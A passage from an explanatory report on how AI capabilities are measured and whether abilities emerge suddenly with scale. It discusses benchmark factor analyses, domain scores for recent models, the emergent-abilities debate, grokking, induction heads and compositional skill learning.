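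Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of such overlap inside models. In *Benchmark Profiling*, they used a set of questions for each of ten abilities, identified the parameters in each model that mattered most for each set, and switched those off, about 1% of the parameters in the relevant layers. They then measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing disappeared on ordinary benchmarks. For example, a model that drops from 70% to 61% on a test where guessing scores 25% has lost (70 − 61)/(70 − 25), or 20%, of its advantage. Every benchmark drew on several abilities. GSM8K, nominally a mathematics test, depended more on stored knowledge and on understanding how things in a passage relate than on quantitative reasoning. However, the three models were small, and another language model generated all the diagnostic questions in multiple-choice form, so some of the damage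 may have been to the skill of answering such questions.

To test whether the factor arises only because newer models are better at everything, Krakauer fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance from the line. The first component still explained 77% of the variance on the five benchmarks, so release date doesn't fully explain the factor. But the test doesn't answer the objection about size, because developers release small and large models in the same month.

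Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tests it directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to. Kearns took results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and compared three ways of modelling them:

- In an ordinary factor model, hidden capabilities produce the scores, and model size plays no part.
- In a model based on scaling laws, capabilities are combinations of benchmark scores that predict other scores, with no allowance for measurement error.
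- In his own model, size influences several capabilities, and these produce the scores with some error.

The ordinary factor model yielded one dominant factor, which appeared to be a proxy for parameter count. When size was included as a separate variable, that factor disappeared and the fit improved on measures that penalise needless complexity. His model also predicted scores on tasks he had left out better than the scaling-law version did. This is good evidence that much of the general factor on that leaderboard reflects scale. It is hard to check whether this holds for the strongest models because their developers rarely publish parameter counts.

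A factor that mostly reflects model size is still useful for prediction. If making models bigger improves all their skills, one number will predict much of their performance. But these predictions should hold only while developers keep improving models in the same way. If developers begin to train for particular skills, those skills can improve faster than the rest.

### Where GPT-6 Astra's scores diverge

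OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a current example of this unevenness. In September 2026 it led the ECI with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics. On software engineering it scored 164, three points behind Fable 5.1, although OpenAI had called it state-of-the-art in that field in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

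According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch calculates these figures by keeping the difficulty and slope of every benchmark from the general index and re-estimating the model's capability from the mathematics benchmarks alone. A score of 170 therefore means that Astra does as well on those benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 170. Two benchmarks in a domain are enough for a score, so small gaps should be interpreted with some caution.

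Such profiles can persist across generations. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows that most Claude models have done better on software and worse on mathematics than their general score would suggest, though for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 the mathematics gap had shrunk to within a point. This looks more like the result of a developer's choices than of chance. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* that mathematics has an advantage besides its checkable answers, because programs can easily produce huge amounts of practice material for it.

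Abilities can also change in opposite directions within one kind of work. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra produced better analysis but worse presentation than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on long office-type tasks.

Epoch's domain scores have two limitations. Epoch scales them all to rise at the same pace as the general index, so they cannot show whether models have improved faster at mathematics than at software. They also compare models only with each other. If every model were excellent at mathematics but very poor at remembering the previous week, a domain score for memory would not reveal that weakness. Detecting weaknesses that all models share requires an outside standard, and the obvious one is human performance.

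### Human abilities as a checklist

The best-known classification of human abilities is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from decades of factor analyses. It has general ability at the top, broad abilities below it, and many narrow skills at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), acquired knowledge, memory and visual processing.

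*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) turns this map into a test for artificial general intelligence, which it defines as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The test covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored about 27% and GPT-5 about 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. It also scored 7 out of 10 for reasoning about new problems, up from zero for GPT-4. Both models got zero for storing new long-term memories.

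The zero follows from how these systems work. A model's parameters normally stay fixed once it is in use, so it loses whatever it learns in one conversation unless the harness saves a note and puts it into a later prompt. Notes can help a lot, but they are a poor substitute for improving with practice. The gap may have persisted after GPT-5. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark based on a complex board game, which suggested that AI systems still struggle to learn from experience.

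The total does not show how much such a gap can matter. With equal weights, a complete inability to form memories lowers the total by at most 10 points, but a person with that condition could hold few jobs, even if they were very good at mathematics. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give both models a total of zero. Neither way of combining the scores is correct in itself, so a score of 57% does not mean that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to human ability.

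Overall scores also tend to miss how well a model knows the limits of its own knowledge. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, none newer than GPT-5, on this and related skills, such as keeping track of what other people believe and recognising that one is being tested. One task checks whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. On the questions that people also answered, the best model scored 66.8, while engineers averaged 66.7, PhD students 65.8 and high-school students 62.7. A 0.1-point lead by the best of 18 models over the average of 12 engineers is not evidence that the model is better. The median model scored 57.9, and most models were well behind people at judging their own thinking and knowledge.

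Newer models may be catching up. Artificial Analysis reports a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should admit that it doesn't know. Astra's accuracy was only modestly higher, so most of the improvement came from declining to answer when it didn't know.

### What a human test measures in a machine

A psychologist can infer a lot from a person's score on a short test because people who do well on it reliably do well on certain other things. The same inference may fail for a model given the same questions. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, versions of three tests that clinicians use on people, and the results show several ways the inference can fail.

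One is a test of spatial working memory in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes already known to be empty. Because a model keeps no memory between turns, the researchers gave it the full history of moves. When people had the same history, their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98, so most of their difficulty had been in remembering. GPT-5 always had the history but scored only 0.63 when it saw the boxes as pictures. Its score rose to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description containing no new information, so it had mostly struggled to read the pictures.

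The researchers also compared which versions of the tests were hard for people and which were hard for models. The patterns were similar only for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For the other eight models, the relationship was near zero or negative.

Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a visual pattern, are the standard test of fluid reasoning in people. Among the models, scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with average scores on other benchmarks, while the three clinical tests together correlated at 0.86. These numbers are rough because there were so few models, but they are a reason not to give a model one famous test and report the result as its "IQ".

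Demand scales avoid some of this by rating the tasks instead of reusing a whole human test. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) defines 18 scales for what a task requires, such as kinds of knowledge, reasoning or attention, with levels from 0 to 5 and above. A language model rated thousands of benchmark questions on every scale. Adding up three numbers scattered through a long report, for instance, would rate high on attention, low on arithmetic and near zero on specialist knowledge. The researchers then plotted each tested model's success rate against the level of demand. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, much as METR's horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

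*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) describes two models with the same average score, one of which fails only on the hardest tasks and the other only on trivial ones. Their curves, unlike the average, can be used to predict how each will do on a harder set of tasks. Demand scales also show when a benchmark tests something other than its name suggests. But the ratings depend on people's ideas of what a task requires, and a model may solve it another way. Real tasks that are demanding in one respect are often demanding in others too, so it is hard to tell which demand caused a failure.

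Dhar and colleagues propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They define generality as a model's expected performance across a range of tasks, which does not require assuming any underlying trait. They point out that models with higher scores on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI do not reliably do better on practical tasks or on LMArena, a site where users vote between answers. But user votes also reward style, so disagreement with them is weak evidence against a test of reasoning.

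This avoids a doubtful assumption, but someone still has to choose the range of tasks, and that choice can determine whether Astra or Fable 5.1 ranks higher. Even a broad range of benchmarks may miss much of what a job involves. In November 2026 Epoch gave some of its own work to Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of its index. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that neither met the standard it sets for employees.

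## What comparisons of small and large models show about sudden abilities

Even if model size accounts for much of a model's overall score, individual skills may not improve steadily as models grow. In 2022, researchers reported dozens of tasks on which small models and models ten times as large scored no better than chance, while the largest models did well. Others soon argued that these jumps came from the way researchers had scored the answers. The dispute matters for forecasting because if abilities can appear without warning, tests of today's models are a poor guide to what the next ones will be able to do.

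### The jumps reported in 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected published results for several families of models, each built by one developer to much the same design in different sizes. The paper counted an ability as emergent if scores stayed near chance over a wide range of training compute and then rose well above chance.

The table lists some of their examples. LaMDA and PaLM are Google's model families, and Gopher and Chinchilla are DeepMind's. The last column, calculated from the compute figures for each family, compares the first successful model with the next smaller one.

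| Task | Family | First model well above chance | Its training compute (FLOP) | Compute relative to the next smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two- and three-digit arithmetic | GPT-3 | 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10^22 | 1.9 times |
| Two- and three-digit arithmetic | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.2 × 10^23 | 5 times |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 14 times |
| MMLU | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 43 times |
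| MMLU | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.6 × 10^23 | 66 times |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 9 times |

Some of these jumps are better evidence of suddenness than others. DeepMind trained no Gopher model between 7 and 280 billion parameters, so the MMLU score could have risen gradually over that range. The GPT-3 arithmetic result is more convincing, because the model just below the jump used about half as much compute as the model just above it.

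The Word in Context benchmark, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, best illustrates how unpredictable sudden abilities are. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it when given one example. Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause was the model's design, in which each token can draw only on the text before it, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM kept the one-directional design and succeeded with about eight times GPT-3's compute. Nobody could have predicted from GPT-3's flat performance curve that more compute would be enough.

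Jumps were common, but many tasks showed none. Wei and colleagues sorted the tasks in BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests, by how performance changed with model size. They listed 58 tasks that improved smoothly and 25 that first rose above chance with the largest GPT-3 or LaMDA model. Other tasks rose above chance only with PaLM or not at all. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task jumped. Arithmetic supplied some of the best-known examples, but a fairly low share of mathematical tasks jumped.

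### How a scoring rule can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offered a simpler explanation, that the models had been improving steadily and the scoring had hidden it. If a model gets each token of a five-token answer right with probability p, and only a completely correct answer earns credit, the chance of credit is p^5.

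| Chance that each token is right (p) | Average number of right tokens (5p) | Chance that the whole answer is right (p^5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 4.75 | 77% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.2 to 0.5 adds, on average, one and a half correct tokens to a five-token answer, and so does raising it from 0.5 to 0.8. But on a plot of how often the whole answer is correct, the first increase is barely visible and the second looks like a breakthrough.

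Scaling laws supply the steady improvement. If the loss per token falls with the number of parameters N as (c/N)^b, then p = e^(−(c/N)^b), and the chance of getting L tokens right is

A(N) = e^(−L(c/N)^b)

This is an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of N, and it starts to rise at a larger N for longer answers. A small test makes the rise look even sharper. At p = 0.2, a model should get about one answer in 3,000 fully right, so it will usually score exactly zero on a test of 1,000 questions.

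The formula treats the tokens as independent and equally hard, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false. When a model adds numbers, for example, a mistake in carrying can spoil the next digit. The formula also assumes that the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. Testers often have the model output its most probable token instead. The model then always produces the right token, even at a probability of 0.4, as long as no other token is more probable. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) extends the explanation to this case by deriving much the same S-shaped curve from a scaling law for how highly a model ranks the right token.

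Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways. First, they gave two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems to four models of the GPT-3 family, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. For answers of four or five digits, the share of fully correct answers jumped with model size. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to reach the right answer, and found that performance improved smoothly with size. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

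Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at BIG-bench, where more than 92% of the jumps that Wei had labelled by hand occurred under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match with the target text, and the other only when the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-bench tasks use those two rules, because if most of them do, most jumps would occur there anyway. Also, about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and ten model families make some 88,000 combinations (Schaeffer and colleagues put the number at about a million), and a few of those will look like breakthroughs by chance.

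"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also describes jumps created on purpose in image models, where the researchers knew of no earlier reports of jumps. As they enlarged a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures, its average error fell smoothly. But when they counted only the pictures whose error was below a cutoff, an "ability" to reconstruct pictures appeared abruptly. They got the same effect with networks that classify handwritten characters when they counted only runs of several correct answers as successes. These experiments prove that a scoring rule is enough to produce a jump, but not that scoring rules produced the jumps in language models.

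### What survives the objection

People who use a model usually need whole answers. A five-digit sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and edit distance counts an error in the thousands the same as an error in the units. For someone who wants a model to do their bookkeeping, the rise from 3% to 77% is real and is the change that matters, even though the chance of getting each digit right rose smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want, and they do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability that jumps under one metric but climbs smoothly under a finer one should still count as emergent. It should if "emergent" means useful only above a certain size, but if it means impossible to foresee, the answer depends on whether anyone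 was tracking the finer metric beforehand.

That condition is hard to meet. Wei and colleagues had already found that, for six of the BIG-bench jumps, the loss on the correct answer fell smoothly even in models whose scores were still near chance. But they could not tell from this at what model size the scores would start to rise sharply. A forecaster has to pick the smooth quantity in advance and know how it translates into success. For five-digit sums, the success rate is roughly p^5. Nobody has an equally simple formula for writing a working program, since many different programs would do. A later section covers how well such forecasts have gone.

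The objection is also weaker for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter and p^5 does not apply. For these, Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. Jumps in the LaMDA family's multiple-choice results disappeared under this score. But a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the subject. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on a randomly chosen option scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, or 1.5 on average. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, even though it is no better at identifying the right one.

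Something like this seems to have happened in LaMDA. On three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues found that larger models gave less extreme probabilities, so the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers rose together. They diverged only at the size where accuracy rose sharply. The smooth improvement before that point was therefore at least partly a loss of unfounded confidence. Overall, the evidence supports the metric explanation well for arithmetic and other answers of several tokens, but much less well for multiple choice.

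### Thresholds in loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, proposed that the threshold for sudden abilities depends on a model's pretraining loss, not its size. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same basic design and the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested many of these models on 12 datasets repeatedly during training.

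Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they were small and trained on a lot of text or larger and trained on less. On eight of the twelve datasets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. MMLU accuracy, for example, stayed around 25% until then, which is chance level for questions with four options. The turning point was the same when they measured the probability that models gave to the correct option, which is a continuous metric. The Brier score did improve before that point, but only to 0.75, the score a model gets by giving all four options equal probability.

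When a developer scales models up in a fixed way, a threshold in loss implies a threshold in compute. As an illustration, a loss of 2.2 on the Chinchilla curve from the first section corresponds to about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP, although the 2.2 comes from Du's text mixture and losses on different texts are not comparable. The account also explains why thresholds in model size keep moving, since a smaller model can reach the same loss if it is trained on more or better text. LLaMA-13B, for example, is smaller than GPT-3 and was trained with less compute, but it scores higher on MMLU.

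The four tests agree on one threshold, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they cover only two kinds of task. MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval are both broad school and professional exams, and the other two are GSM8K and its Chinese translation. The check with continuous metrics covered only the exams, so the GSM8K threshold could still come from all-or-nothing scoring. Du and colleagues also observed that performance started to improve late and then climbed gradually. Their results are good evidence that some abilities begin to improve only after a model has reached a certain general level, but not that those abilities then arrive all at once.

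### Tasks on which larger models first do worse

A flat curve may also hide two opposite trends. The first clear cases came from tasks on which larger models did worse, an effect known as inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a contest that offered up to $250,000 in prizes for examples. Entrants had to explain why their task mattered and show results for GPT-3 models of different sizes. The organisers identified eleven tasks that showed the effect.

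Most of the downward trends did not last. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested PaLM models on the same tasks, the largest of which was trained with five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Scores still fell with size on only four of the eleven tasks. On six, they fell and then rose again.

The proposed reason is that these tasks contain an easier "distractor" task, which models learn first. The NeQA question set, for example, adds a negation to ordinary questions. Suppose each question has two options. A small model that answers at random scores 50%. A medium model could answer 90% of the original questions correctly, but it answers as if the "not" were absent, so it scores 10%. A large model that could answer the same share of the original questions, and also takes the "not" into account, scores 90%. The medium model has learned more than the small one, though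 its score is 40 points lower. Someone who saw only the first two results would probably conclude that scaling was making models worse.

*U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2025) proposes that this pattern explains some of the sudden jumps. Wu and Lo tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty, measured by how much probability the models below the jump gave to the right option. On the hardest questions, performance first fell with compute and then rose. On the easiest, it rose, fell, and then rose again. Below the jump, the two trends roughly cancelled, so average performance stayed flat. The average began to rise sharply at about the point where performance on the easy questions started to improve for the second time. Five BIG-bench tasks showed versions of the same pattern.

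Wu and Lo attribute the dip on easy questions to overfitting, in which models of intermediate size become too sensitive to accidental features of their training data. They attribute the dip on hard questions to distractors, but their own examples leave some doubt about this. One hard question asks where heat "doesn't flow from", and small models gave the correct option an average probability of only 18%. The option that would be right without "doesn't" got 29%, as expected if the models overlooked that word, but an option that would be wrong either way also got 29%.

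The grouping itself could also produce some of the pattern. Models below the threshold were, on average, guessing, so the "easy" questions may include many that they happened to guess right. If somewhat larger models made the same guesses more confidently, scores would rise on those questions and fall on the "hard" ones without any change in knowledge. An easy question about public support for the US Social Security Act in 1935 may be an example. Small models gave 44%, 30%, 17% and 9% to options A to D. The right answer was A, but models that simply preferred the first option, or the option with the largest percentage, would have done equally well. Reordering the options would show how much of the effect comes from guessing.

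Even if the flat average is mostly guesswork, it hid a good deal of change. Splitting a benchmark into groups of questions can reveal changes that a better metric alone would miss. In Wu and Lo's data, a continuous score smoothed out the jump on a test of questions in Persian but left sharp rises on MMLU and arithmetic.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Another account explains the seemingly new language abilities of large models by in-context learning, which is a model's use of the examples in its prompt to work out what to do. Lu and colleagues argued in 2024 that these abilities are merely a consequence of in-context learning, according to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, similarly notes that some supposedly emergent abilities break down into memory, knowledge of language and the inference of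 a task from examples.

This is plausible for much of the 2022 evidence, because the models in those comparisons usually saw a few worked examples before each question. A large model might beat a small one at unscrambling words because it is better at recognising the task from two examples. One general skill that improves with size would then explain dozens of separate surprises. It would still be unclear why that skill improves and whether it does so suddenly.

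Du's results make it unlikely that in-context learning explains every threshold. The four tests on which scores began improving late all used examples in the prompt, as Lu's account would predict. But RACE, a multiple-choice reading test in much the same format as MMLU, also used examples, and scores on it improved from the beginning. If models above a loss of 2.2 had been unable to use examples or answer in the right format, scores on RACE should have been flat too. Du and colleagues suspect that the difference is difficulty, since RACE supplies a passage that contains the answer and MMLU requires the model to know it.

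Current models can do most of these tasks from an instruction alone, but that does not settle the matter either. Developers now train models extensively to follow instructions, and that training may do what the examples used to do. A fairer test would compare models of different sizes, with and without examples, before any such training.

### Why finished models make poor experiments

Most of this evidence comes from models that developers built for other reasons, and such models rarely differ in size alone. The GPT-3 family allows an unusually clean comparison because OpenAI trained every size on 300 billion tokens. In the LaMDA family, the model with 29 billion parameters was trained on 132 billion tokens and the next larger model on 292 billion. The larger model was the first to succeed at the arithmetic task, which might be due to its size, the extra text, or both. The largest Chinchilla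 model had ten times as many parameters as the next smaller one and was trained on nearly seven times as much text.

Comparisons between model families are even worse at isolating the effect of size. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-bench tasks on which PaLM's 62-billion-parameter model beat chance while a LaMDA model and a GPT-3 model, both more than twice as large, did not. The reason may be PaLM's better training data, which included more code and more languages, or the way PaLM splits numbers into digits. Nobody has separated these possible causes, because that would require training such a model again for each one.

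Training methods can also change the model size at which an ability appears. In one early study, fine-tuning on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and began to help only at around 68 billion. Shortly afterwards, another team got it to work at 11 billion with a different design. The threshold in the first study was specific to its recipe, although at the time it looked like a general effect of model size.

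Newer models have the same problem. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (Steele and Katz, 2026) reports tests of four models on puzzles that require combining facts from different documents. LLaMA-3 with 8 billion parameters solved 5 of 15, while the older LLaMA-2 with 13 billion solved 1. When a harness divided the work among three agents, LLaMA-3 solved 12 and LLaMA-2 solved 3. The smaller model's advantage presumably comes from better training. The paper also estimates a threshold of about 50 billion parameters, which it calls highly speculative. The estimate comes from fitting a curve with four adjustable constants to three of the paper's own data points and one from earlier literature. A curve that flexible can pass close to almost any four rising points.

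The 2022 comparison would be hard to repeat properly on the strongest models of 2025 and 2026. Their sizes are mostly undisclosed, and they have gone through different amounts of reinforcement learning, which can change scores even when size stays the same. A plot of their scores against estimated compute would combine the effects of size and reinforcement learning in a single line.

Even if the models in a family differed only in size, there would usually be just one of each size, which is a small sample if chance affects training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that results from runs differing only in their random starting point can fall into two separate clusters, even under a continuous metric. A jump between a smaller and a larger model could therefore mean only that the larger model's run happened to land in the higher cluster.

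## What controlled training experiments show about how an ability forms

Researchers who train their own models can change one thing at a time, which is rarely possible when comparing finished models. They can also repeat a run and save copies of the network during training (checkpoints). To keep the computation manageable, they use small models and often artificial tasks. Their experiments show several ways an ability can appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly, and that chance affects results more than most comparisons of model sizes take into account.

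### A circuit for copying

Current language models are transformers, networks whose attention heads calculate, for each token, how much information to take from each earlier token. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied one kind of attention head, the induction head, in 34 transformers. When a token reappears in a text, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it before. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where "The Dursleys" appears several times, this helps a model predict "leys" after "Durs".

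To continue a repeated sequence, a transformer needs two attention heads in different layers. The first adds to each token a record of the token before it. The second, the induction head, finds the token whose record matches the current token and copies that token. A one-layer transformer can't chain these two steps.

To measure how much a model gains from context, Olsson and colleagues compared its loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. Early in training, the loss on the 500th token was lower by less than 0.15. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this gap grew to about 0.4, which means the model gave the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as near its start. The gap then stayed at about 0.4 in models of very different sizes.

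Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a small bump, the only one in all of training. That is remarkable because the curve averages over every kind of token, so learning arithmetic, for example, would not visibly change it. The models got worse at some predictions, such as the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Induction heads and the ability to use context may have appeared together because the models had learned to chain layers in general, which would make induction heads and other useful circuits possible. To test this, Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a single head could use each token together with its predecessor. One-layer models then acquired the ability, and deeper models acquired it earlier. When the researchers switched off the induction heads in small attention-only models, almost all the gain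 from context disappeared. This is strong evidence of causation in small models. For large models, they had no such test and only about 15 checkpoints per run, so the evidence there is only correlational.

A circuit can also replace a cruder solution. In the small artificial task used in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the model first learned to choose at random between the two labels in its prompt. Then induction heads formed and accuracy jumped to 99.99%. The first-layer heads had reduced the loss earlier in training, but by the end, removing their direct contribution made almost no difference.

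More recent work shows that such circuits can be what holds an ability back. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used Pythia, a public family of language models with many checkpoints. They took the last checkpoint before a model could continue a repeated sequence and the first one after. Then they copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one and changed nothing else. That recovered most of the missing performance, so the rest of the network was already nearly ready. (The checkpoints are about 2 billion training tokens apart, so "abrupt" here leaves room for a change that took a while.)

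They also trained small transformers on a puzzle in which each output bit depended on three of 16 input bits. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped whenever the network learned which three bits mattered for one of the outputs. With the right attention pattern built in, the network learned smoothly and almost at once, so the hard part was finding which bits to attend to. Without the built-in pattern, networks always learned puzzles in which very few or very many bits mattered, but by the time the input reached 32 bits, they could no longer learn the puzzles in between.

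### Progress that test scores hide

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap round at 97 as hours do at 12. Every number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to infer the other half from patterns in the entries it was given. It got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps, apparently by memorising them. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved for 100,000 steps, then climbed to near-perfect at close to a million. This delayed generalisation is now called grokking.

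Grokking is less sudden than its reputation suggests. By these figures, the rise in accuracy on held-out data took several times as long as the delay before it, and it looks sudden only on a chart that gives each tenfold increase in steps the same width. Power and colleagues also chose settings that made the delay long. With more training data, accuracy on the training data and accuracy on held-out data stay close together.

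Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it generalised after around 10,000 passes through them. The finished network turns each number into an angle, so that adding two numbers means adding two angles. To add a and b, it gives each candidate answer c a score that is roughly

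score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where the sum runs over five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. One value of k would not be enough in practice. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. Over all five values, equally weighted, it scores about 1.4 and the right answer scores 5.

Removing these five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% slightly improved it. That is about as good as evidence for a mechanism gets in this field. It also let the researchers measure progress from the inside. One measure is the loss when only the five frequencies remain, and the other is the loss when only they are missing. Both changed steadily while test accuracy was still flat. Nanda and colleagues distinguish three phases:

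- The network memorises the training examples.
- The general circuit grows alongside the memorised answers.
- Weight decay, a rule that keeps shrinking the parameters, clears the memorised answers away.

Test accuracy jumps only in the last phase, after the network has already learned the general method.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a related account in which the two solutions compete and weight decay favours the more efficient one. Experiments confirmed the account's prediction that a network could also go back from generalising to memorising. But weight decay can't fully explain grokking, because Power's division example used none. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or a similar pressure on the parameters, so something else in Power's training procedure may have had a similar effect.

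Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks, by changing the size of the starting parameters. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it even in linear regression. Grokking can therefore happen in many kinds of learning system, but whether it does depends a good deal on the set-up.

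The internal measures are of limited use for forecasting because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues needed the trained network to know which five frequencies to track. Their work shows that a flat test score can hide steady progress, but nobody could have used these measures as a warning during the first training run.

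### Tasks that need several skills

If a task needs three independent skills with success rates of 90%, 90% and 20%, a model will complete it about 16% of the time. Raising only the weakest rate to 90% increases this to about 73%. The ability to do a task can therefore seem to appear suddenly when the model learns the last skill it needs.

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) describes a small image generator trained on pictures of a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small. The training set contained large red circles and three other kinds of picture, each differing from them in one property. The researchers then asked the model for combinations it had never seen. It managed rough shapes and sizes by the 4th pass through the data. Around the 20th pass, it could produce unseen combinations one property away from a training example.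 Around the 40th, it could suddenly draw a small blue triangle, which was two properties away from the nearest training example.

The paper's score was the product of three probabilities, for shape, colour and size, so the objection that scoring rules create jumps applies here too. An average of the three rose smoothly. The separate curves show that the model learned colour last, which kept the score low until then. If the other two probabilities were already high, the jump in the score came mostly from a jump in colour, and multiplication explains less of it than the paper's title suggests.

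Okawa and colleagues add a simple formula. Suppose a model has a chance p of learning each skill at every training step and never forgets one. The chance that it has all n skills after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 10%, this gives:

| Training steps | One skill | All of five skills | All of ten skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 65% | 12% | 1% |
| 20 | 88% | 52% | 27% |
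| 30 | 96% | 81% | 65% |
| 40 | 99% | 93% | 86% |

The ten-skill task almost never succeeds at step 10 but is more likely than not to succeed by step 30. Yet its success rate climbs no faster than the one-skill task's, taking about 28 steps to go from 10% to 90%, compared with 21 for one skill. The extra skills add a long flat stretch at the beginning, while the model learns things that don't show up in the task score. The formula also implies that much harder tasks can become achievable soon after easier ones. A task that needs one skill reaches 50% at step 7, one that needs ten at step 26, and one that needs a hundred at step 48.

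That last result depends on the skills being independent and equally easy to learn. In the same experiments, when the researchers picked training examples in which one property occurred only with triangles, the model drew triangles where it should have drawn circles. Further training on missing combinations didn't fix this, and in some cases it overwrote what the model had already learned. Okawa and colleagues compare their models to laboratory mice, which are good for generating hypotheses, and warn against applying the results directly to large systems.

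### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that the loss can follow a smooth scaling law even if skills arrive in jumps, because the curve is an average over a huge number of jumps. They assume that what a model learns comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first.

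Suppose each prediction depends on a single skill, and skill k is the relevant one with probability

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A prediction has an average loss of b if the model lacks the skill and a lower loss of a if it has it. A model with the first n skills then has an expected loss of

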